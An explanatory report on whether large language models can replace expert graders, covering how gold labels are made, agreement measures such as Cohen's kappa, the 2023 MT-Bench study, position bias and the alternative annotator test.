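# Can AI models replace expert graders, and how would one verify that a model grades like an expert?

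## What expert graders do and what replacing them would mean

An expert grader is a person with recognised training in a field who judges the quality of work in it, such as an examiner marking a law paper, a consultant reviewing a diagnosis or a mathematician scoring a proof. Expert graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. In the last few years, researchers and companies have passed much of this work to large language models, AI systems that read and write text. These model graders give a grade, label or preference in place of a person, a practice the technical literature calls "LLM-as-a-judge". This report asks whether a model can do the expert's job, and how anyone could show that it can when the experts who would have to certify it make mistakes themselves.

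### Work that no answer key can check

Some work hardly needs a grader, such as a program that can be run to see if it crashes or a sum whose answer can be compared with a key. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that there is no comparable check for the quality of a free-form response, and human judgement defines what counts as correct.

The boundary is blurred even in software, where mechanical checking works best. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, in which automated tests decide whether an AI system has fixed a fault in a real program. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed code that had passed those tests to four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the programs. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each piece. According to The Decoder, a technology news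 site, they would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real projects can also be too strict, because their writers meant them to validate one particular change, not every valid solution.

### What the grades are for

AI researchers use expert grades to compare systems, train them and label data. For a comparison by the publisher Thomson Reuters, 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks like those they meet at work (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). For each task, an editor saw two anonymous answers in random order, one of them from the company's own system, and chose the better one. The study used lawyers rather than crowd workers because several answers may read equally well even though one of them is subtly wrong.

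In training, the system learns from the grades. Developers collect preferences between answers, fit a "reward model" that predicts those preferences, and then adjust the main system so that its answers score well. Models often do this grading already. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four models to grade legal answers and turned the grades into preferences. Switching from one model's grades to another's left 91.7% of the preferences unchanged and reversed only 1.2%. This suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but it doesn't show whether lawyers would have had the same preferences.

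Labelling research data is the least visible use. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studied how AI models respond when users disagree with them, had too many responses for people to label, so a model labelled them all and an expert labelled a sample of 320. On one difficult label, the model agreed with the expert about as well as a second expert did (0.52 against 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance).

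Most of these uses need one correct label per item. Some studies, however, examine the disagreement between people, which Omar and colleagues treat as a separate goal. Models may be poorly suited to it. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a Thai bar examination on which three examiners split where the grading rules did not cover the issue. Of 26 model graders, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

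### Making gold labels

Checking whether any grader is right requires a grade to compare with. Researchers usually get this grade, called a gold label, from several experts and treat it as correct.

Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which starts with a written guideline that defines the labels, the rating scale and how to handle borderline cases. An earlier analysis that they cite found at least one of eight recurring faults, such as ambiguous definitions, in 77% of guidelines from major conferences on language processing. Experts then try the guideline on a small batch of deliberately awkward items, each grading alone before they discuss the results and revise the text. They then grade the full set, again independently, because if they discussed the items first, their agreement would not show that the guideline works. The researchers measure how far the experts agree and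 send the disputed items back to them. If two experts cannot settle an item, a neutral third decides.

Practice varies, mostly in how disagreements are resolved. In *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, two people labelled a pilot set blind, repeating this until their agreement was stable, and domain experts later adjudicated the disputes. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts each graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7, then reviewed their disagreements together and agreed on one grade. This avoids bringing in a third expert, but the more persuasive of the two can prevail. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) have a senior expert adjudicate. Where they think reasonable experts differ, they put the item to a larger group and, if that fails, take a majority vote.

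A vote among experts produces a label without removing their disagreement. Goldfarb and colleagues write, "Expert consensus is not the same as objective truth", and leave open whether another panel of equally qualified experts would have set different labels. They test the model grader on a held-out set of gold-labelled items, which were not used to build it. This guards against tuning the grader to the test items, but not against errors in the panel's labels.

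### Forms of model grading

The simplest way to use a model grader is to show it one piece of work and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods and their drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 6 systems make 15 pairs and 60 make 1,770. Single scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the grading model changes. With either method, the prompt can include a reference answer.

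In rubric grading, the grader awards points for each item on a written list of criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the grader therefore does not have to decide what quality means. The form of grading often depends on its purpose. Pairwise comparison suits collecting preferences, but a student wants a mark and an explanation of what was missing, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) observes that this requires an absolute score.

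The evidence is mixed on which form of grading comes closest to expert judgement. On a set of legal questions, Chen and colleagues found that a model's single overall score correlated only 0.35 with the judgement of four legal experts. A method that drew criteria from each gold answer, and checked separately whether the response covered them and whether its claims had support, reached 0.78. Yet *SoK* reports a study in which attorneys recovered the order of the answers' levels almost perfectly when comparing pairs but barely at all when scoring against a rubric. The model grader also matched the attorneys' ordering better when it compared pairs. The two approaches can be combined by giving a pairwise grader the rubric, and on US examinations this did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

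### The 2023 MT-Bench study

The modern claim that a model can replace human graders goes back largely to Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, each with a follow-up question. Six models, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, answered them. GPT-4 and 58 people compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted its verdict as a tie if it changed with the order.

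Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The well-known 85% agreement figure excludes at least a third of the votes, those in which the person or GPT-4 had no clear preference. It also depends on which models are compared. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

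The figure for agreement between humans may also be too low, for a reason Zheng and colleagues explain. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the human agreement rate is one third. A model that votes A agrees with two of the three people, which is twice the human rate, even though the model is no better than the two people who voted the same way. A fairer ceiling is how often a person agrees with the human majority, which for the first question was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 66% looks much less like parity when compared with 81%.

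Most of the labelers the study calls "expert-level" were graduate students, from more than ten universities, who were paid $20 for judging 20 questions. They received questions at random rather than by field. They were certainly more skilled than the average crowd worker, but a chemistry student comparing two travel blogs is not an expert grader in the sense used here. The study showed that GPT-4 matched the preferences of educated general readers. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and later sections describe the current state.

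### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a model can replace expert graders may mean any of three things. The most modest is that the model can replace one person on a panel of graders and the panel will still agree about as well as before. Omar and colleagues set a default limit under which the swap may increase the panel's disagreement by at most a tenth. In their trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, models met this condition in 95 of 201 pairings, using the best prompt for each.

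Another claim is that the model's grades produce the right average, pass rate or ranking overall. This can be true even when individual grades are wrong, because errors can cancel out, and false even when most grades are right, if the errors lean one way. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) checked both the individual grades and the overall result. It compared three candidate models with the majority vote of three attorneys, and the models agreed with that majority better than the attorneys did on average (a kappa of 0.708 to 0.726 against 0.644), even though each attorney's own vote counted toward the majority. It then chose the model whose pass rate was closest to the attorneys', since a stricter or more lenient grader would have shifted every score in the benchmark.

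A model grader can rank AI systems in the same order as an expert and still misjudge how good they are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a model grader found 8.8% of answers useful to a practising lawyer, whereas a legal expert with two student assistants found 41.8% useful. The ranking of the AI systems stayed the same, so the model's grades were reliable for choosing between systems but misleading about whether the systems were good enough to use. Using a model can also change the test itself. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) finds that a grammar benchmark becomes easier when a model replaces the people who check its pairs of sentences.

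The strongest claim is expert proficiency, which means that the model grades as correctly as a competent expert across the whole range of work in question, including hard cases. Agreement with people does not establish this. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, yet it could not reliably mark elementary arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weak models, and showed it each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. On a question about the total price of some books, it correctly calculated subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but gave the sum as $295, the figure in one of the answers it was grading. It reached the right total, $280, when given the question without the answers. The failures fell to 6 of 20 when the prompt told it to solve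 the problem first, and to 3 of 20 when it had its own earlier solution as a reference.

### The case for substitution and the case against

Advocates of replacing expert graders with models cite cost, speed, consistency and coverage. In *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts cost about $1.50 per item each. That is a small expense for the 50 items they scored, but having three experts grade 100,000 items would cost $450,000. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a finding by Croxford and colleagues (2025) that a model took 96% less time than human experts to evaluate clinical material. Advocates also argue that one model can apply the same standard throughout, while experts on a panel apply different ones, and that a model can grade every item when people can grade only a sample. These advantages need to be tested separately, because consistency is useful only if the standard is right,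 and saving time or money helps only if the grades are good enough for their purpose.

The first objection to replacing expert graders concerns validity, or whether the grades measure what they are supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers mostly validate model graders by correlating them with human ratings, which proves little where the ratings are poor. A mistake that model and human graders both make also looks like agreement. Models can share errors with one another too. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders were consistent among themselves but not with people, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) keeps models out of the reference labels for fear of a common blind spot. Model graders also depend on the experts they would replace. When Goldfarb and colleagues gave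 a model standards written by experts, it picked out bad sources with a kappa of 0.79 against the experts, compared with 0.03 without the standards, although the unaided version had only one round of refinement. Someone with expertise has to rebuild those standards for every new field. The last objection concerns accountability. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a company cannot credibly grade its own products, though they have an interest in this view because the lead authors' firm, Forum AI, builds independent evaluations. Accountability matters regardless of that interest, because a candidate who fails an examination can ask the examiner for reasons, and if a model did the marking, some person still has to answer for the grade.

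## Measuring how far a model agrees with experts

Most studies that compare a model grader with experts report how far the two agree. Researchers calculate agreement in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same grades.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which the model and the expert give the same grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, the median was 83% across the 13 studies that reported this measure. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each grade is. If experts pass 80% of answers, a grader that passes every answer will agree with them 80% of the time.

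Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach if each gave out grades at random in their usual proportions:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

Suppose an expert and a model grade the same 100 answers. Each passes 80, and they agree on 84. By chance alone, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68% and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. If each had passed 50 answers instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

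| | Each passes 80 of 100 | Each passes 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 72 | 42 |
| Both fail | 12 | 42 |
| Expert passes, model fails | 8 | 8 |
| Expert fails, model passes | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The failing answers account for the difference. In the left-hand column, the expert failed 20 answers and the model passed 8 of them, or 40%. In the right-hand column, the expert failed 50 and the model passed 8 of them, or 16%.

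The same thing happens in real data. One study in the health care review had 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three model graders with one another. On one category, their agreement was high but kappa was very low because nearly all the items had the same label.

Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad work in the set. A grader that correctly labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 against the correct labels when half the answers are good, but 0.43 when 95% are good. Kappas from sets with different mixes are therefore not directly comparable. It helps to also report sensitivity, the share of good work that the grader labels correctly, and specificity, the share of bad work that it labels correctly.

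Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders, to missing grades and to scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all the graders' pooled grades. For two graders and unordered labels, alpha is usually very close to kappa. *DeepSurvey* (2026) notes that it is also close to Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for panels, when no grades are missing. Like kappa, alpha depends on the mix of work being graded. Because it is a single figure for the whole panel, it can also hide one grader who disagrees strongly with the rest.

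### Grades on a scale

On a scale from 1 to 10, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 6 and 7 as just as bad as one between 1 and 10. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. The usual version, quadratic weighting, squares the distance, so differences of one, two and three points get penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed average penalty divided by the average penalty expected by chance. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses plain kappa for its unordered labels and quadratic weighting for an ordered score.

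Weighting can give too much credit for near misses. Suppose an expert gives each mark from 1 to 5 equally often, and a model swaps the 1s and 2s, swaps the 3s and 4s, and matches the expert only on the 5s. They agree on 20% of the items, which is the chance level, so plain kappa is 0, but quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.80. The weighted figure may fairly reflect how well the model sorts work into a rough order. But if 4 is the pass mark, the model gets the pass-or-fail result wrong for 40% of the candidates.

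Some studies instead report how often the model's mark is within one point of the expert's. This measure makes agreement look higher on short scales. Two graders who pick marks at random are within one point of each other 28% of the time on a ten-point scale and 78% of the time on a three-point scale. On the three-point scale, a grader who always gives the middle mark is always within one point of the expert.

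Correlation measures whether the model's marks rise and fall with the expert's, and it is unaffected by how harsh the model is. If an expert gives four essays 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a model gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give an essay the same mark. With a pass mark of 6, the model fails two of the four essays, all of which the expert passed. Correlation also tends to be higher when a set contains both very good and very bad work, because almost any grader can tell those apart.

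*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with people on 1,994 answers. Three people with relevant expertise had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa. The other nine, a quarter of the models that did well on correlation, did not agree with people closely enough on the actual scores.

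### Expert–expert agreement as the yardstick

There are rules of thumb for how high kappa should be. Han and colleagues use a 1977 scale that labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. These thresholds don't account for how hard the grading is. A kappa of 0.55 would be poor for marking arithmetic, but it might be as good as anyone achieves when judging the originality of a research proposal.

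For that reason, researchers usually have several experts grade the same items independently, then compare the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *DeepSurvey*, where the task was to compare pairs of AI-written literature surveys, the model's average kappa with the experts was 0.65, and the average between experts was 0.70. Agreement also varies from one pair of experts to another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* had five annotators, who form ten pairs with ten different kappas, and it compares the model's result with that whole range.

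A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, especially when the experts make many random errors and apply different standards. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, so agreement between experts should not be treated as the highest score a model can reach.

A model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, so the experts' agreement rate is not a ceiling for the model. Suppose two experts grade yes/no items, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%) or both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%), which adds up to 74.5%. A perfect grader would agree with either expert 85% of the time, which is 10.5 percentage points higher, and every disagreement would be the expert's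 mistake.

The same arithmetic makes weak and strong graders look more alike than they are. A grader who is right 80% of the time agrees with one of these experts on 71% of items (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15), while a perfect grader agrees on 85%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore becomes a 14-point difference in agreement. If the experts were right only 70% of the time, the difference in agreement would be 8 points.

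The grader who is right 80% of the time agrees with experts only 3.5 points less often than the experts agree with each other (74.5%). On 100 items, an ordinary sample size, an agreement rate has a standard error of more than 4 points, so a study of that size could easily miss the difference.

Comparing the model with several experts at once helps. The majority vote of three such experts is right about 94% of the time, so a perfect grader would agree with it on 94% of items and the 80% grader on 76%. All of this assumes the experts' errors are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often but be no more accurate.

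Models sometimes agree with human graders more closely than the humans agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the model grader's kappa across four labels was 0.67 against one expert, while a second expert's was 0.58, although the second expert graded only 100 of the 320 responses. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.801 between people and up to 0.813 between a model and people. They call four of the models "super-consistent" and say that this could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the task. The category rests on tiny differences, since one of the four had a kappa of 0.804 while GPT-4.5, at 0.806, was classed as "human-like". Agreement figures alone can't show whether a model is more reliable or is oversimplifying, so one has to examine the items on which the model and the experts differ.

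A model grader can also have a kappa close to a second expert's and still often mislabel responses on which the experts agree. The most difficult label in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* records whether a response kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The model grader's kappa on this label was almost as high as the second expert's, but the model gave the agreed label on only 44.9% of the responses where the two experts agreed. One would expect a competent grader to make most of its mistakes where experts disagree. Most of the model's mistakes on the agreed responses were about how far the claim had been revised, since the figure rose to 85.2% when the four options were merged into two, one for claims broadly kept and one for claims given up.

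### Twenty-one model graders on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested agreement measures on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models from nine companies, ranging from small, cheap models to the strongest then on sale. The models graded three benchmarks. MT-Bench contributed 2,391 pairwise comparisons with human preferences, which allow ties. JudgeBench has 350 items, many in mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

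| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement, lowest to highest model | 79–85% | 65–96% | 83–96% |
| Kappa, lowest to highest model | 0.38–0.51 | 0.27–0.88 | 0.62–0.90 |
| Average gap between the two, in points | 39 | 24 | 10 |

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that percent agreement was higher than kappa for every model on every benchmark. On MT-Bench the gap was between 34 and 41 points, and a model with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which only kappa corrects for.

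On MT-Bench, however, the 85% agreement figure leaves out every item that the human grader called a tie, while the kappa of 0.48 is calculated on all three labels, including ties. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on the three labels at about one third. At that rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement with ties included, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4. So about 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 come from including ties, and only about 17 come from the correction for chance. If the models had agreed with people on 85% of all items, including ties, their kappa would have been about 0.78.

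The gap also depends on how good the grader is. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

so the gap grows with the share of items on which the grader and the label disagree. When there are two equally common labels, it is equal to that share. On RewardBench the average model disagreed with the label on about 9% of pairs, and the average gap was about 10 points. Norman and colleagues write that the size of the overstatement depends on the benchmark and not on the grader, but on JudgeBench it ran from 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 38 for Mixtral 8x22B. Their advice to report kappa next to any percentage is still sound. The 39-point figure is not a measure of how much luck there is in a model's grades.

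RewardBench also shows, in an extreme form, how kappa depends on the mix of labels. Its standard files always list the chosen answer first, so the correct label is always "first", chance agreement equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 for every model, even very good ones. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order to get usable figures.

The models' rankings changed a good deal from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven models moved by at least four places between two of the benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

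Part of the explanation is that the benchmarks measure different things, since a grader may be good at predicting which answer people will like and bad at spotting a wrong proof. The other part is that MT-Bench barely separates the models. Its kappas span 0.135, and neighbours in the ranking are on average less than 0.01 apart, so a trivial difference can move a model several places. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, and 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Two years of progress were clear on JudgeBench, which checks graders against correct answers, but hardly showed on MT-Bench, which compares them with human preferences. One would expect this if noise in human labels makes real differences look smaller.

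These results are limited to English benchmarks. Norman and colleagues also switched off or restricted reasoning in most of the models that have a built-in reasoning stage, to keep the comparison even. Those models might grade better with reasoning on, and their makers have since released stronger models.

### Reliability and validity

A grader should be reliable as well as valid, meaning that it gives the same work the same grade each time. Reliability is easier to test because the test needs no experts. One can run the model on the same work several times and compare the grades.

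Norman and colleagues measured test–retest reliability for 17 of their models, with three to five runs per item. Two of the most repeatable models also had the most position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, at 0.992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988. To check for position bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders, so that an unbiased grader would favour each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate of favouring one position was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 37% of items when the order changed, and its kappa was only 0.289.

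A grader can repeat its verdicts perfectly and still be useless, for example by always choosing the first answer. Norman and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output and so partly explains the high repeatability. Earlier work they cite found that models repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

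Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did not have this problem. They were highly repeatable and changed their verdicts on only about 2% of JudgeBench items when the order of the answers changed. Reliability figures alone would not have distinguished them from Qwen 3 8B, so Norman and colleagues recommend measuring repeatability and position bias together, and testing a grader on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

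### When more than one grade is defensible

All the measures so far assume that each item has one correct grade, but some items have two reasonable grades, as with the Thai bar question on which the examiners split. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies still make graders choose a single option, and Guerdan and colleagues show that this can make the wrong model look best.

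Suppose experts label 100 comments as toxic or not. The answer is clear for 60 of them, and either label is defensible for the other 40. When the experts have to choose, they label all 40 doubtful comments "not toxic". Model A labels the 60 clear comments correctly but labels the doubtful ones "toxic", so it agrees with the experts on 60% of the comments. Model B gets 20 of the clear comments wrong but labels the doubtful ones "not toxic", so it agrees on 80%. Model B scores higher, even though 20 of its labels are wrong and all of Model A's are defensible.

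Guerdan and colleagues propose asking graders for a "response set", meaning every grade they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. In tests with 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial models, choosing a model grader by its agreement with forced choices led to one that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the theory. It treats observed grades as the product of three things: which grades people find reasonable, the mistakes they make in reporting them, and how they choose when more than one seems reasonable. Forcing people to pick one answer mixes these together. If 70% of experts answer "yes", it may be that 70% think only "yes" is right and 30% think only "no" is, or that all of them find both answers acceptable and 70% happen to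 pick "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes reporting mistakes, researchers can infer the underlying views from the choices only when the options cover every case, for instance by including a "maybe" for items on which both answers are reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues illustrate the consequences of making raters choose a single option with a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows how many of the people who picked it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decision to allow or remove a comment 61% of the time and Mistral Small 6%. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. The recorded choices are the same under either assumption, so agreement with them favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both cases. The extreme figures suggest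 that Mistral Small flagged nearly every comment, so the example shows how the assumption can change which model scores higher, but it isn't a reason to prefer Mistral Small.

In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, going from one human rating per item to three improved the choice of model grader more than any other change they tried. But one rating per item did as well as three if the options covered every case. Random errors by the human graders, even at a rate of 30%, mattered less than how people and models settled doubtful items. Where only forced-choice ratings exist, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the distribution of the model's answers on each item with the distribution of human answers, rather than with the majority human label.

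## Statistical tests for letting a model take a human grader's place

The model grader in *DeepSurvey* agreed with the experts slightly less than the experts agreed with one another. Whether it could take an expert's place depends on how large a shortfall is acceptable and whether the sample is large enough to rule out a shortfall bigger than that.

A non-inferiority test can show whether a model grades well enough to replace experts. It assumes that the model is worse than the experts by at least a margin fixed in advance, and the model passes only if the data clearly contradict this. If there is too little data, the model fails. An ordinary significance test doesn't help, because it assumes that the model and the experts are equally good, and a study of ten items will hardly ever find a difference unless the model is very poor.

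Since 2025, researchers have proposed three tests along these lines for model graders. The tests differ most in how they set the margin.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare a model with at least three people, usually on 50 to 100 items. They assume that no gold labels exist, so they use the people's labels as the reference.

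Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have graded the same items. The test first leaves Anna out and checks, for each item, whether her grade or the model's is closer to the grades that Ben and Clara gave. For labels such as "pass" and "fail", closeness is measured by the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical marks, it is measured by the root-mean-square distance from their marks. The closer grade earns a point, and in a tie both do.

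Let ρ_person be the share of items on which Anna gets a point and ρ_model the share on which the model does. The model wins against Anna if there is significant evidence that

ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

where ε is the margin, an allowance for the fact that people cost more than models. To test this, one takes Anna's point minus the model's point on each item, which is 1, 0 or −1. If these differences have mean d̄ and standard deviation s over n items, the test statistic is

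t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

and a large negative value favours the model.

The same comparison follows for Ben and for Clara. Three tests give three chances of a false win, and the tests are not independent, because each person's result depends on the other people's grades. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It sorts the p-values of the m people from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

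(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three people, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The correction uses the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold. The model beats the person with that p-value and everyone earlier in the list. The share of people it beats is its winning rate, ω. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5, which on a panel of three means beating at least two people.

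Suppose that, out of 100 items, Anna is closer to the others on 22, the model is closer on 16, and they tie on the remaining 62. Then ρ_person is 0.84, ρ_model is 0.78, d̄ is 0.06 and s is 0.617.

| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| d̄ − ε | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| t | −2.27 | −0.65 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.013 | 0.26 |
| Model wins against Anna, before correction | Yes | No |

The grades are the same in both columns, and only the margin differs. Even the win at a margin of 0.2 is provisional, because its p-value of 0.013 is above the first corrected threshold of 0.009. It counts only if the model also does well against Ben or Clara.

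To rank several models, Calderon and colleagues average ρ_model over everyone on the panel. They describe the result as the probability that the model's grade is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen panel member. Ties count in the model's favour, which can make it look better than it is. In the example, ρ_model is 0.78 for Anna, although the model beat her on only 16 items.

### Results on ten datasets

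Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3. All six are now old, so the results are better evidence of how the test behaves than of what current models can do. The models received instructions but no graded examples, and two of them could not process images.

| Task | Human graders | ε | Models that passed |
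|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Relations between words | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Framing of climate news | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
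| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

On the three tasks with expert graders, only 2 of 18 attempts succeeded, even though those tasks had the most generous margin. On the other seven tasks, 23 of 38 succeeded. The tasks also differ in other ways, so expertise may not fully explain the gap. The skilled graders of skin lesions were undergraduates, so passing on that task doesn't mean that a model could replace a dermatologist.

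All six models failed on MT-Bench, the dataset on which GPT-4 had appeared to match people in 2023. But on average only about two people had graded each item, so excluding one usually left a single person to compare with. Failing a test with so few graders is weak evidence that a model is worse than people.

The failures on SummEval are easier to explain. Experts rated summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. Most of the models gave it far less often and failed. Mistral gave it 97% of the time and passed on this aspect, although its correlation with the experts was only 0.10. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would also pass. Their remedy is to weight the items so that rare grades count as much as common ones. Showing the models four graded examples also brought their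 use of the scale closer to the experts', and Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini then passed on SummEval.

Results also varied within a task. On skin lesions, all four models passed on the number of colours and the presence of a bluish glow, two passed on structures such as dots, and none passed on asymmetry or the irregularity of the border. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat every human grader on the five features combined but failed on two of them, which a test of the combined grades alone would not have shown.

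The emotional-support data come from ten questions about replies to queer teenagers. Five of the six models passed the test for judging whether a reply was sensitive. None passed for judging whether a reply suited the teenager's mental state, gave accurate information and resources, seemed authentic, or dealt with the whole situation. On each of the other five questions, one or two models passed.

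Omar and colleagues later ran the same test with 11 text models, most of them newer, and a margin of 0.1. Six passed on SummEval. Part of the improvement over the original trial must come from the set-up, because one of the six was a version of Llama 3.1, which had failed in that trial. The later test used a smaller set of ratings and each model's best prompt.

### How large the margin should be

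The largest margin, 0.2, is for experts, so a model is allowed to fall further short when it replaces experts than when it replaces crowd workers. This seems backwards, because people usually turn to experts when mistakes are serious.

Calderon and colleagues justify the larger margin mainly because experts are expensive and hard to find. Replacing them with a model saves more, so a user may reasonably accept a larger loss of quality. They add that experts are more reliable than crowd workers and so set a higher standard. They recommend a smaller margin when the people on a panel agree poorly. They also accept any margin that a researcher can justify, for example because mistakes would have serious consequences.

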